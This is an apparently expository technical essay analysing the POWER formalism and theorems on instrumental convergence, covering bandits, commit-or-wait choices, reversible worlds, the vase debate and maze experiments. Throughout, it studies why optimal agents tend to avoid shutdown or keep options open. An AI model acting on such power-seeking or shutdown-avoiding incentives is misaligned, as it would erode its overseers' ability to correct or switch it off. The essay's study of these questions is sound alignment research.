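The belief breaks the tie only when each cake has its own ending. In that case, a cashier who suggests lemon cake is formally seeking POWER, but the 0.8 is just the reward for lemon cake. The agent can do exactly one thing in each ending, so the endings don't differ in how many goals they could serve.

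The manager has the same beliefs about the cakes in every row, and the rows differ because the models count rewards differently. When the queue moves on, a suggestion gives a reward once, and the definition of POWER subtracts it as present reward. A terminal state gives a reward at every step, and the definition subtracts only the first. So if one terminal state has more POWER than another, that only means someone expects it to give more reward.

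### One chance in k

Equal POWER doesn't by itself settle which suggestion is optimal, or for how many goals. In the queue, suggesting cake a to customer x has the value

$$R(x)+\gamma R(x,a)+\gamma^2 W_R$$

Only R(x, a) depends on the cake, so the cashier does best by suggesting the cake with the highest immediate reward, at every discount rate between 0 and 1 and in the limit at either end. The same is true in the other models. The discount rate can change the difference in value between two cakes, but not their order. At γ = 0.9, under the manager's belief, lemon beats carrot by 0.27 if the suggestion is rewarded once and by 2.7 if it is rewarded at every step forever.

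If k suggestions have IID rewards from a continuous distribution, ties have probability zero and each suggestion is equally likely to have the highest reward, so each is optimal with probability 1/k. For example, with three cakes and rewards uniform between 0 and 1, a cake with reward r beats both of the others with probability r², and the average of r² over that range is 1/3.

In the fork, the shares of the three first moves diverged as γ approached 1. The cashier's shares stay at one third for every γ. Under Theorem 10 of the 2020 draft, instrumental convergence does not occur when optimal policies can't change with the discount rate.

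The figure of 1/k depends on some details. If the reward is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise, and each cake independently has an even chance of either, ties are common. A cake is then among the best if its reward is 1 or if all three rewards are 0, so each cake has a probability of 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 of being optimal. In the model where the café closes, the average-reward standard from the last section gives no weight to anything before the closing, so every suggestion is optimal for every goal. Neither change favours one cake over another. The calculation also assumes that each suggestion has a definite reward, because a gamble is less often the best of several options.

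### Two cakes out of three

Even a bandit looks lopsided if we group two of its options and compare them with the third. The rewards 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three cakes in six ways, and each cake is best in two of them. So "carrot or chocolate" contains the best cake in four of the six, compared with two for lemon.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) applies the same arithmetic to a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes, one of which is immediate death. It also extends the arithmetic to agents that don't choose optimally, including one in a bandit problem, under a condition called retargetability.

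Turner and Tadepalli's bandit has five actions with fixed rewards, which the agent doesn't know at the start. The agent gets 100 trials. On most, it takes the action that has looked best so far, and on the rest it explores by trying another at random. At the end it settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. An agent that explores on a fifth of its trials finds the best action with probability at least 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. Turner and Tadepalli then compare one action with the other four. They prove that the reshufflings of the rewards in which training is more likely to end on one of the four outnumber the reverse cases by at least four to one.

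This tendency is not evidence of power-seeking in a bandit, although the paper's title might suggest it. An agent that ignores rewards and picks an action at random also picks one of the four with probability 4/5, as Turner and Tadepalli note. Such an agent has no goals for the four actions to serve. The tendency comes from the size of the group, and whoever does the counting chooses the group. Lemon loses by two to one against "carrot or chocolate", but "lemon or carrot" beats chocolate by the same margin, and "lemon or chocolate" beats carrot. Each cake wins two of these contests and loses one.

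Counting actions can even lead us to expect an agent to choose a fatal move. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts on a platform and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. Turner and Tadepalli imagine that the player will die unless the first move is down the ladder. If an agent considers only a reward attached to its first move, it will choose one of the four fatal moves in four fifths of the reshufflings of those rewards. If the rewards instead depend on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour going down the ladder, because only that move keeps the player alive to reach the rest of the game. Counting actions and counting outcomes therefore lead to opposite predictions about the first move.

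Only the second prediction is about power. Turner and Tadepalli make a similar distinction when they list cases where their results are less worrying. One case is agents whose choices can be redirected among actions but not among final outcomes. They add that such agents are also less useful in practice.

The museum visitor who takes the gallery door can still choose between the gallery and the café. The cashier has no move like that, because "carrot or chocolate" is only an observer's name for two separate suggestions. Once the cashier has suggested carrot, chocolate is no more available than it would have been after lemon. Suppose the cashier could instead make two choices in a row, first offering "something without lemon" and then picking the cake. With separate endings, that offer would be the best first choice for a farsighted cashier in two thirds of the reshufflings, and it would keep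 more options open than lemon does.

### When answers affect what comes next

The equality fails as soon as a suggestion influences the queue. Suppose the lemon cake is so bad that, each time the cashier suggests it, the café closes for good with probability q. POWER after the other two cakes is still $(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[W_R]$, although $W_R$ now takes the risk of closing into account. After lemon it is

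$$(1-q)\,(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[W_R]+q\,\mathbb E[R(\text{closed})]$$

The difference is q times the gap in value between an open café and a closed one. With uniform IID rewards and γ = 0.9, a cashier who never suggested lemon would average about 0.579 per step, and the optimal cashier does at least as well. The closed café averages 0.5. So suggesting lemon lowers POWER by at least 0.079q, and by at most q because all rewards lie between 0 and 1. A slight influence on the queue therefore makes only a slight difference. In a real task that is nearly a bandit, the effect on POWER should be small, though the tie is no longer exact.

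Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, model the training of a language model as a contextual bandit in which the prompt is the context, the complete response is the action, and the reward is for the response as a whole. The prompts come from a fixed distribution, so the model's answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. By the argument about the queue, no answer gives the model more power in this problem than any other, whatever the reward function.

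Counting the complete response as one action matters here. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token rules out every response that begins differently. Described token by token, the same task does contain moves that close off options, and a token that ends the response early leaves fewer possibilities than one that continues it. If only the complete response earns a reward and there is no discounting along the way, the best response is the same in both descriptions. But the half-finished responses differ in POWER, and the one-action model doesn't include them.

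Tasks with several turns don't fit the bandit model, even when each complete response counts as one action. *RAGEN* (2025), a paper on training language models as agents, contrasts the usual single-turn training on prompts from a dataset with interactive tasks, where the environment returns a new state after each action. It models the interactive tasks as MDPs. If an agent deletes a file on one turn, it can't read that file on the next, so the equal-power proof no longer applies.

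The proof covers only optimal choices within the bandit. A developer can train a model entirely on single answers and then connect it to tools or give it a memory, so that its answers do change what it sees next, and the proof doesn't apply to that new setting. Training never directly rewarded the model for keeping its options open, which is a reason to expect that it hasn't learned to do so, but the bandit's rewards don't determine how the model behaves in situations that never came up in training. Turner and Tadepalli make the related point in a footnote that reward changes how a network generalises, but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward outside the situations it trained on. Predicting what such a model will do with its tools therefore requires evidence from the trained model about what it learned from the single answers.

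## Two choices in a row: how little structure creates an incentive

In the bandit, all suggestions leave the cashier with equal POWER. But unequal POWER alone does not produce a tendency in behaviour. The smallest example has two states, *on* and *off*. An agent that is on can stay on or switch itself off, and *off* is terminal. Here and in the rest of this section, rewards are IID and uniform between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

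POWER is 2/3 at *on* and 1/2 at *off* at every discount rate, as with r₁ and ∅ in the fork. It is higher at *on* because the agent can still settle in the better of two states from there. But staying on is optimal for only half of all reward functions, those that give *on* a higher reward than *off*.

The extra POWER comes entirely from the option of switching off later, and an agent that already knows its reward function has no use for that option. It should switch off immediately if *off* is better and stay on forever if *on* is better.

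An action can even give more POWER than another and be optimal less often. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (TurnTrout, 2019; TurnTrout is Alex Turner's forum name) gives an example about careers. A person can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third, with college still available afterwards. Trade school gives more POWER because it keeps all three careers available. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, going straight to college is best two times out of three, because trade school delays anyone who wants one of the college careers. The post calls an action instrumentally convergent when optimal agents are more likely to take it than the alternative, so the convergent choice here is college.

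### Commit or wait

A tendency towards the state with more POWER appears once the agent has a second choice. At the start, it can *commit* and go to a terminal state x, or *wait* and go to a state w. From w it must move to one of two other terminal states, y or z. The cashier who could first offer "something without lemon" and then pick the cake was in this position.

Write M for the larger of R(y) and R(z). After the start, committing yields R(x) at every step, while waiting yields R(w) once and then M at every step. Turning both into weighted averages per step gives

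$$\text{commit: } R(x)\qquad\qquad \text{wait: } (1-\gamma)\,R(w)+\gamma M$$

Both values lie between 0 and 1. R(x) is uniform and independent of the rewards on the other side, so the probability that it falls below any given number v in that range is v itself. The probability that waiting is better is therefore just the average value of waiting:

$$\mathbb P(\text{wait})=(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12+\gamma\cdot\tfrac23=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{6}$$

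In their 2020 draft, Turner and colleagues write these shares as (3 − γ)/6 for committing and (3 + γ)/12 for each of the two endings reachable by waiting.

| Discount rate γ | POWER after committing | POWER after waiting | Committing is optimal | Waiting is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 35% | 65% |
| → 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 33.3% | 66.7% |

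The gap in POWER is 1/6 in every row, and the share for waiting exceeds one half by γ times that gap. The same difference in POWER can therefore accompany no tendency to wait or a two-to-one majority for waiting, depending on how much weight the agent gives to what happens after the next step.

Greater patience favors waiting under some reward functions and committing under others. If R(x) is 0.7, R(w) is 0.2 and M is 0.9, the agent should commit when γ is below 5/7 and wait when it is above. If R(x) is 0.6, R(w) is 0.9 and M is 0.5, an impatient agent waits to collect the reward at w, while a patient one commits. As γ rises from 0 to 1, a quarter of all reward functions switch from committing to waiting, and a twelfth switch from waiting to committing. The difference between these shares is the 1/6 in the formula.

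### Removing one ingredient at a time

At γ = 0 the agent compares R(x) with R(w) and ignores y and z. The two rewards come from the same distribution, so each action is optimal half the time.

Suppose instead that z doesn't exist, so that w leads only to y. Waiting is then worth (1 − γ)R(w) + γR(y), which averages 1/2, and by the same argument as before, waiting is optimal half the time at every discount rate. As Turner and colleagues point out in their draft, this even split depends on the distribution. Suppose each state has reward 1 with probability 0.1 and reward 0 otherwise. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, waiting is strictly better for 17.1% of reward functions and committing for 9.9%, with ties in the rest. Waiting leads through two states, so there are two chances that one of them has the rare reward. If each state instead has reward 1 with probability 0.9, the two percentages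 swap, because there are two chances that a state on the longer route has reward 0. Neither route offers any further choice in this version, so neither result comes from keeping options open.

The third change gives both actions equal options by making committing lead to its own intermediate state, from which two terminal states can be reached. Swapping the rewards between the two sides turns every goal that favours waiting into one that favours committing, and vice versa. The split is therefore even for any IID distribution at any discount rate, and the vote over reshufflings is tied for every reward function.

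Irreversibility is an ingredient too, since an agent that could return from x would lose little by trying it first.

The formula also depends on averaging over uniform rewards. Counting which choice is best across all the permutations of one particular set of rewards can favor committing instead. For example, the rewards 1, 0.95, 0.8 and 0 can be assigned to x, w, y and z in 24 ways. At γ = 0.5, committing is best in 14 of them and waiting in 10. Three of the rewards are close together, so choosing between y and z gains little, while passing through w loses a lot if w has the 0. At γ = 0.9, waiting is best in 14 and committing in 10, and in the farsighted limit waiting is best in 16 and committing in 8.

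Two choices in a row are enough to create the incentive, but at moderate discount rates it is a tendency under a particular way of drawing goals. Waiting is the better choice under most assignments of every set of four different rewards only in the limit as discounting disappears.

### Which choices can depend on the discount rate

"Farsighted" here describes how much weight an agent gives to later rewards, not how far ahead it can see. An agent with γ = 0 may know the whole map, including y and z, and still give no weight to anything beyond the next step. Another agent may care about the distant future but be able to plan only a few steps ahead. When a commenter confused the two, TurnTrout replied that the theorems concern only the discount rate, and agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent with a short planning range. Because such an agent can't yet tell which options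 it will need, it may have a reason to collect them that the optimal agent in the two-state example lacks.

For worlds without chance, Theorem 10 of the 2020 draft gives the exact condition under which the discount rate can matter to a choice. Suppose the agent at a state s can move to u or to v. For some reward function, the best move from s changes with γ if and only if one can choose u and v so that some state t is one step from v but not from u, and at least one of the following is true:

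- t is not one step from s;
- an agent at u can neither stay there nor move to v.

In the first case, the agent can reach a reward only by passing through v. In the second, it may like u best but be unable to stay there.

The commit-or-wait example meets the condition. With x as u, w as v and y as t, y is one step from w but not from x, and two steps from the start. A one-shot bandit with separate endings doesn't meet it, because each ending leads only to itself. So t would have to be the ending v, which is one step from the start, and an agent at the ending u can stay there. The two-state example fails for the same reason, which is why staying on was optimal for half of all goals at any discount rate.

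At γ = 0, with IID rewards and deterministic transitions, all the states one step away are equally likely to have the highest reward, so no move is optimal more often than another and there is no instrumental convergence (Corollary 16 of the draft). If no reward function's best move changes with γ, the moves remain equally likely to be optimal at every other discount rate. The condition is therefore necessary for a tendency to arise, but it isn't sufficient. When both actions lead to equal options, the best move still changes for some reward functions as γ rises, but as many switch in one direction as in the other.

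Chance has to be excluded here because it can make one action optimal less often than the others, even when the agent is completely short-sighted and no action gives it any further control. Suppose two of three actions each lead to one state, while the third leads to one of two other states with equal probability. At γ = 0 the third action is worth the average of two rewards, which is seldom very high, so it is optimal for 7/24 of reward functions (about 29%), while each of the other two is optimal for about 35%.

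### How close to 1 is farsighted enough?

A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it is optimal at all discount rates γ close enough to 1. In a finite MDP, every reward function has such a policy. Turner and colleagues show that the value of any fixed policy is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The values of two policies can therefore cross only a limited number of times as γ increases, unless they are identical, and after the last crossing their ranking no longer changes.

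But how close γ must be to 1 depends on the goal. If R(x) is 0.899, R(w) is 0 and M is 0.9, waiting becomes optimal only when γ exceeds about 0.9989. Other goals have thresholds arbitrarily close to 1, so the share of goals for which waiting is optimal keeps rising as γ approaches 1.

Blackwell optimality also breaks ties that the average-reward standard leaves open. If x and y both have reward 1 and w has 0, committing and waiting give the same long-run average, so both are average-optimal. But at every discount rate below 1 the agent should commit, because waiting means one step without reward. With continuous IID rewards such ties have probability zero, and the two standards give the same shares. They give different results in the version of Pac-Man where every game ends on the same screen.

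### Delay

The options behind "wait" are worth less to a discounting agent if it takes longer to reach them. Proposition 4 of the 2020 draft covers a corridor, a row of states in which each leads only to the next. If the agent is ℓ steps from the end of the corridor, its POWER is a mixture of the average reward and the POWER at the far end:

$$\text{POWER}(s_0,\gamma)=(1-\gamma^{\ell})\,\mathbb E[R]+\gamma^{\ell}\,\text{POWER}(s_\ell,\gamma)$$

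Here $\mathbb E[R]$ is the average reward of a single state. The agent can't control the rewards it collects in the corridor, so each step there has an expected reward of $\mathbb E[R]$, and the value of the choice at the end is multiplied by γ for every step.

The same discount applies to behaviour. If an agent that waits passes through m states before it can choose, including the state where it chooses, then waiting is optimal with probability 1/2 + γᵐ/6. With ten such states, that probability is 55.8% at γ = 0.9 and 65.1% at γ = 0.99. The excess over one half falls to half its maximum when m is about 7 at γ = 0.9 and about 69 at γ = 0.99.

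In the farsighted limit, the share is two thirds whether the corridor has one state or a million. Such an agent would accept any finite delay to keep y and z within reach, so the theorems about average reward can disregard how long it takes to avoid shutdown. For an agent with a fixed discount rate below 1, a long enough corridor removes almost all of the incentive.

### More options behind the same door

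Now let n terminal states lie behind w instead of two. The best of n uniform rewards averages n/(n + 1), so

$$\mathbb P(\text{wait})=\frac{1-\gamma}{2}+\gamma\,\frac{n}{n+1}$$

| Options behind "wait" | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 58.3% | 65% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 70.5% | 86.8% | 90.9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 75.0% | 94.9% | 99.9% |

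In the limit, only the number of places where the agent can end up matters. The 2020 draft illustrates this with a gridworld of eleven squares from a standard AI textbook, in which the agent can stay on any square for ever. With continuous IID rewards, 10/11 of reward functions make it optimal for a farsighted agent to avoid ending up on the square that the textbook treats as a failure. Ten options behind "wait" give the same figure, because there too one ending is compared with ten others. The figure would also be 10/11 for the square that the textbook treats as the goal, because it depends on the number of alternatives and not on how bad any square is.

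An earlier attempt at a quantitative result started from POWER, as Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explained in a comment on TurnTrout's post. It divides the POWER of a state among the options that are optimal for at least one goal. If one group of options contributes at least 2K times as much as another, it must be optimal at least K times as often. In the commit-or-wait example, the farsighted POWER of the start is 3/4, and x, y and z contribute 1/4 each. Waiting contributes twice as much as committing, so K is 1, and the theorem guarantees only that waiting is optimal at least as often as committing, although it is actually optimal twice as often. TurnTrout conceded that the result was partly circular, because calculating the contributions requires already knowing how often each option is optimal.

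Turner and Tadepalli obtained a better bound in 2022 by counting exchanges. They say that one set of options contains n copies of another if n exchanges of states each turn the smaller set into part of the larger one and leave the other copies unchanged. In the commit-or-wait example, exchanging x with y leaves z unchanged, and exchanging x with z leaves y unchanged. Applying these exchanges to a reward function that makes x the best ending gives two reward functions for which waiting is better, and different starting functions never give the same result. So among the reshufflings of any reward function, those that make waiting strictly better in the long run outnumber those that make committing strictly better by at least two to one. In general the ratio is at least n to one, and the larger set is at least as good as the smaller one in at least n/(n + 1) of the reshufflings.

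In the fork, n is 3, so avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of any reward function's reshufflings. The 2021 theorems guaranteed only half. This three-quarters bound matches the 25% limit on shutdown in the fork, but it also covers rewards with ties, so the three quarters can include goals that are indifferent between shutdown and survival. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same reward satisfies the bound without favouring survival. The bound still resolves the 2021 paper's open question by showing that more exchanges guarantee a stronger tendency.

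Turner and Tadepalli add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately. That is plausible for average reward, given the number of final screens, but the estimate doesn't carry over to agents that discount. Suppose an agent can either enter a terminal state at once or move to a single alternative state w, and rewards are uniform IID. The alternative is worth at most (1 − γ)R(w) + γ, however many options lie behind it. Entering the terminal state is therefore optimal for at least (1 − γ)/2 of reward functions, or 5,000 in a million at γ = 0.99.

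## A world in which every move can be undone

In the commit-or-wait example, the agent could never leave x, y or z, and it could never return to the start. In this version, it can undo every move. The five states are the same, but the agent can move in both directions between the start and x, between the start and w, and between w and each of y and z. It can also stay where it is. The names "commit" and "wait" no longer fit the first moves, because an agent at x can go back to the start. Rewards are again IID and uniform between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise.

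### Why POWER evens out

In the one-way version, POWER was 1/2 at x and 2/3 at w, however patient the agent was. With return moves, the gap disappears in the farsighted limit. This follows from Theorem 17 in Turner and colleagues' 2020 draft, which covers worlds without chance. If the agent can get from state s to state s′, its farsighted POWER is at least as high at s as at s′, and it is strictly higher if and only if the agent can reach some cycle from s that it can't reach from s′. A *cycle* is a loop of states that the agent can repeat forever, and staying in one state counts as a loop of length one.

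In the limit, only the average reward on the best reachable cycle matters. An agent at s can move to s′ and use the best cycle available from there, and the steps it takes to get there don't affect the average, so POWER at s can't be lower than at s′. If the agent can reach some cycle from s but not from s′, that cycle is the best one for some share of reward functions, and for those the agent does strictly better from s.

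In the five-state world, the agent can get from any state to any other, so it has the same cycles available wherever it is. In all five states, its farsighted POWER is 5/6, the average of the highest of five rewards.

A lasting gap in POWER requires a move that puts at least one cycle permanently out of reach, which is a narrower condition than irreversibility. In the fork, an agent that goes from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ can never return to ℓ₀, so this is an option-closing move. But the agent could not have stayed at ℓ₀ or come back to it in any case, so it loses no cycle and no POWER.

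### How large the gap can be for a discounting agent

An agent that discounts does care where it is standing, because a walk takes time. Turner and colleagues' Proposition 5.5 limits how much this can matter. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and all rewards lie between b and c, then

$$\left|\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)-\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)\right|\;\leq\;(c-b)(1-\gamma)$$

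With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap is at most 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The 2020 draft had a looser limit, (1 − γ)/γ, which equals 1 at γ = 0.5 and so excludes no possible gap.

One can derive the published limit by imagining that the agent at s steps to s′ first. It receives the reward of s′ once and can then do everything that s′ allows, one step late. Therefore

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)\;\geq\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E[R(s')]+\gamma\,\text{POWER}(s',\gamma)$$

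So POWER at s′ exceeds POWER at s by at most (1 − γ) times the difference between POWER at s′ and the average reward of s′. This difference is at most c − b.

For the five-state world, a direct calculation gives these values:

| POWER at | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.796 | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| y or z | 0.667 | 0.720 | 0.803 | 0.830 | 0.833 |
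| start | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.818 | 0.832 | 0.833 |
| w | 0.800 | 0.808 | 0.826 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

At γ = 0.9, the largest gap between neighbours is about 0.023, well below the limit of 0.1. For states further apart the limits add up, so x and w, two steps apart, could differ by up to 0.2, but they differ by 0.03.

### Most goals still favour one direction

One might expect the tendency in behaviour to vanish along with the gap in POWER, but it grows instead. From the next step on, staying at the start for good is worth R(start) per step, and settling at x is worth R(x). An agent that moves to w can settle there or go on to the better of y and z. With M for the larger of R(y) and R(z), this is worth

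$$W=\max\{R(w),\;(1-\gamma)R(w)+\gamma M\}$$

Walking back and forth is never strictly better than settling somewhere, so these are the only plans that matter. R(start) and R(x) are both below W with probability W², so the share of reward functions that favour moving to w is

$$\mathbb P(\text{towards }w)=\mathbb E[W^2]=\frac{5+2\gamma+2\gamma^2}{15}$$

The other two first moves share the rest equally.

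| First move | γ = 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| towards w | 33.3% | 43.3% | 56.1% | 60% |
| to x | 33.3% | 28.3% | 21.9% | 20% |
| stay at the start | 33.3% | 28.3% | 21.9% | 20% |

The 60% doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly distributed. Five different rewards can be arranged among the five states in 120 ways, and in 72 of them the highest reward is at w, y or z. A patient enough agent goes straight to the highest reward, so it starts by moving to w in those 72 cases only.

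Irreversibility is therefore necessary for a lasting gap in POWER, but optimal agents can show some statistical tendencies without it. Here they tend to go toward w because three of the five places to settle lie in that direction. They aren't keeping options open by going that way, because every move can be undone.

The shares also ignore how much reward is at stake for each goal. In the reversible world, an agent that goes to x when it should have gone to w can be back at the start two steps later, so it loses less than 2 units of reward in total at any discount rate. In the one-way version, the same mistake can lose it nearly 1/(1 − γ) units, or 100 at γ = 0.99. A one-off bonus of 2 for visiting x first would therefore be enough to persuade every agent in the reversible world, however patient, but no fixed bonus would persuade every agent in the one-way world. This assumes that the agent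 can make the return move itself, which a robot can't do once someone has switched it off, even if its owner intends to switch it back on.

Under average reward, even this small loss disappears. The agent can visit x, come back and then go to its preferred state, because a finite detour does not affect the long-run average. Every first move is therefore optimal for every reward function, provided that the agent may choose differently when it passes the start again. (A policy, strictly defined, fixes one action for each state, so an agent whose policy sends it from the start to x would go back to x every time it returned.) An agent that is free to vary its choice shows a preference for w only if it discounts at least slightly.

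POWER can even be equal everywhere at every discount rate while optimal agents still favour some moves. All states have equal POWER in a *vertex transitive* world, meaning one whose map looks the same from every state (Corollary 6 of the draft). A ring of five states is an example. In the farsighted limit, staying put is optimal there for a fifth of reward functions, and setting off in each direction is optimal for two fifths.

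Turner and colleagues mention a less obvious case, a triangular prism where the agent can move along any edge or stay at its corner. All six corners have the same POWER, but some first moves are optimal more often than others. With uniform rewards and a farsighted agent, crossing to the other triangle is optimal for about 32% of reward functions, each of the two moves within the triangle for about 26%, and staying for about 17%. Crossing lies on a shortest route to both of the corners that are two moves away, while each move within the triangle lies on a shortest route to only one.

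### Do the 2021 theorems cover reversible moves?

Ofer, a forum commenter who debated the 2021 paper with Turner at length, objected that its theorems don't apply in states from which the agent can take a reversible action. He added that a reader has to work through about 20 definitions to discover this. Thorstad notes that most later power-seeking theorems build on the same model, so the scope of the theorems matters beyond that paper.

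Turner replied with a simpler criterion for agents that maximise average reward. It applies the conditions of Theorem 6.13 to the cycles that the agent can reach after each of two actions. He agreed that the paper should have explained this. He said he had concentrated on survival because a dead agent can't do any of the things that a living one can, so death automatically meets the condition of no shared states.

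In the five-state world, an agent can reach the same cycles after moving to x as after moving to w, so this condition fails completely. Ofer is right that the theorem about long-run outcomes doesn't rank first moves here. The theorem still applies to where agents end up, and more goals are best served at w, y or z than at x.

Proposition 6.9 doesn't cover the five-state world as described either. The agent can return to the start after moving to x, which violates the condition for POWER. It can also stay at the start, a third move that keeps all the same states reachable, which violates the condition for optimality.

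But the objection doesn't hold for all reversible actions. Suppose the agent can no longer stay at the start and must move to either x or w, with everything else unchanged. Every move can still be undone. Exchanging x and w turns what the agent can do by always choosing x into part of what it can do by always choosing w, and there is no third move, so the result about optimality applies. Moving to w is therefore optimal in at least as many reshufflings as moving to x, at every discount rate. The return moves still rule out the comparison of POWER, but they don't prevent this result, because an agent that already knows its goal has no reason to choose differently when it returns to the start.

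### The vase

Ofer and Turner also disagreed about an example with both reversible and irreversible moves, in which a robot crosses a room containing a vase. The robot can retrace its steps but can't repair the vase if it breaks it. Turner and colleagues suggest that the robot will tend not to break the vase, because doing so strictly reduces what it can do later.

Ofer answered with a swap of his own. For any goal, he exchanged the reward of each state that has an intact vase with the reward of the matching state that has a broken one. This turns goals that favour an intact vase into goals that favour a broken one, and vice versa, and leaves indifferent goals unchanged. So goals that favour an intact vase can't be a majority. Turner replied that this argument works when the agent is fully patient and the question is whether the vase ends up broken. His own claim, which he admitted he had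 not specified well, was that most goals don't favour breaking the vase *immediately*, at any discount rate. Ofer thought the same swap refuted this version too.

We can settle the point with a small model. A robot in a hall must enter a room with two spots. It always arrives at spot 1 and can't return to the hall. It can knock over a vase on the way in. At each step inside, it can stay where it is or change spots, and it can knock the vase over while doing either.

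Proposition 6.9 applies to this model. Swapping "intact" and "broken" at each spot turns everything the robot can do after breaking the vase into something it can do with the vase intact. The robot can't get back to the hall, and it has only two first moves. The proposition therefore guarantees that entering carefully is optimal in at least as many reshufflings as breaking the vase immediately.

With uniform rewards and a farsighted robot, the four combinations of spot and vase are equally likely to be the best place to settle:

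| Best place to settle | Best way to enter |
|---|---|
| spot 1, vase intact | carefully |
| spot 2, vase intact | carefully |
| spot 1, vase broken | break the vase |
| spot 2, vase broken | either, depending on the rewards at spot 1 |

In the last case, the robot can break the vase on the way in or on its way to spot 2. Either way it passes through spot 1 once, so it chooses the version of spot 1 with more reward, and each version has more half the time. Entering carefully is therefore optimal for 5/8 of reward functions and breaking the vase at once for 3/8, although the vase ends up broken for half of them. In this model, Ofer is right about the vase's final condition and Turner is right about the robot's first move.

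Careful entry is optimal for most reward functions only if the robot can break the vase later without losing time. Suppose the vase stands at spot 1 and can be broken only there, and that breaking it after a careful entry takes a separate step. A robot that wants the vase broken then gains nothing by waiting, and the two ways of entering are each optimal for half of all reward functions at every discount rate. The proposition still holds, but only as a tie, as in the two-state example of the last section.

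Ordinary rooms can also fail to meet the proposition's conditions. A robot in the middle of the floor usually has several harmless moves, each of which keeps the same later states within reach, and this violates the proviso about third moves. If the vase blocks a square that the robot could otherwise use, breaking it opens up an option as well as closing some, and the simple exchange no longer works. So the suggestion about vases is true of some rooms, but the proposition doesn't establish it for rooms in general.

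### POWER in mazes

Experiments on small grids show how POWER shifts as an agent becomes more patient. In a series that Harris describes in *Summary of the sequence*, an agent moves up, down, left or right to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Harris drew many reward functions at random, giving each cell an independent uniform reward between 0 and 1. He computed the optimal policy for each function and averaged the results to get the POWER of every cell.

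On a three-by-three grid, the centre cell had the most POWER. It is at most two steps from any other cell, whereas opposite corners are four steps apart. In a maze at γ = 0.01, POWER was highest at junctions, lower in corridors and lowest at dead ends, and it was about the same at all cells of one type. The theory predicts this pattern. At γ = 0, POWER is the average of the highest reward among the current cell and those one step away. This is 2/3 at a dead end with two choices, 3/4 in a corridor with three, and 4/5 at a junction with four.

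At γ = 0.99, the high values had moved to a few cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions that each offer four choices. The far corner is at least 10 steps from the first, while every cell is within 7 steps of the second. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both, but a farsighted one has more at the second. High values also shifted from local junctions to central positions in a larger, irregular grid of 220 cells.

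Harris describes this as instrumental value concentrating in fewer and fewer states as the planning horizon grows. That describes the pattern correctly, but it could mislead readers about the size of the differences. As he notes, the colours in his animation run from the lowest to the highest value within each frame, so a small difference can look like a large one. He adds that POWER rises everywhere as the agent becomes more patient.

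Every move in these grids can be undone, so Proposition 5.5 applies to each pair of neighbouring cells. At γ = 0.99, neighbours differ in POWER by at most 0.01, and the centre and a corner of the small grid differ by at most 0.02, compared with 0.083 at γ = 0. As γ approaches 1, the POWER of all nine cells approaches 0.9. The ranking of cells is therefore clearer for a patient agent, but the agent's position matters less.

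Harris cautiously suggests that several farsighted agents might compete for the few central cells. For an agent alone in a reversible maze, a central cell offers only shorter walks, so competition would need another cause, such as one agent's ability to take options away from another. He reports that in a later experiment with two agents, one valued the option of trapping the other in a dead-end corridor, and a trapped agent can no longer undo its moves.

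In reply to a commenter, Harris also predicted that an agent's POWER would rise as it heads for a junction on the way to its goal, then fall as it leaves the junction for the goal. This happens in the five-state world, where at γ = 0.9 the POWER of an agent walking from x to y rises from 0.796 to 0.818 to 0.826, then falls to 0.803. The agent has lost very little POWER at y because it could still leave, whereas Harris expected an agent with a single fixed goal to end up with none.

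The same commenter wondered whether a baby has more power than an adult, since every decision in a finite life rules something out. Harris proposed testing this by sending the agent to an inescapable "death" state after a set number of turns. Theorem 17 already settles this for a farsighted agent. The agent can't become younger, so every step is irreversible, but the death state is the only cycle it can reach. With uniform rewards, farsighted POWER is therefore 1/2 at every age, and only an agent that discounts the future has more POWER when young.

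## A text channel that nothing can shut off

A chatbot can't unsend a message, so each message, unlike a move in the five-state world, permanently rules out every conversation that would have begun differently. Yet in one version of the chatbot's problem, every message leaves it with the same POWER.

Ofer and Turner argued about this version in 2021. Ofer's example was a sales chatbot. An episode is one exchange with a customer, and the state is all the text the two have written so far. Ofer asked whether that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer closes the browser window. If it does, he said, POWER with IID rewards is the same in every state. Turner agreed and saw no problem with that result.

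### A tree that looks the same down every branch

Suppose the chatbot sends five messages, choosing each from a menu of ten. Assume for now that the text so far determines the customer's reply. Each text then leads to ten longer texts, and different routes never lead to the same text, because the text includes every message sent. A map with this shape is called a *regular tree*.

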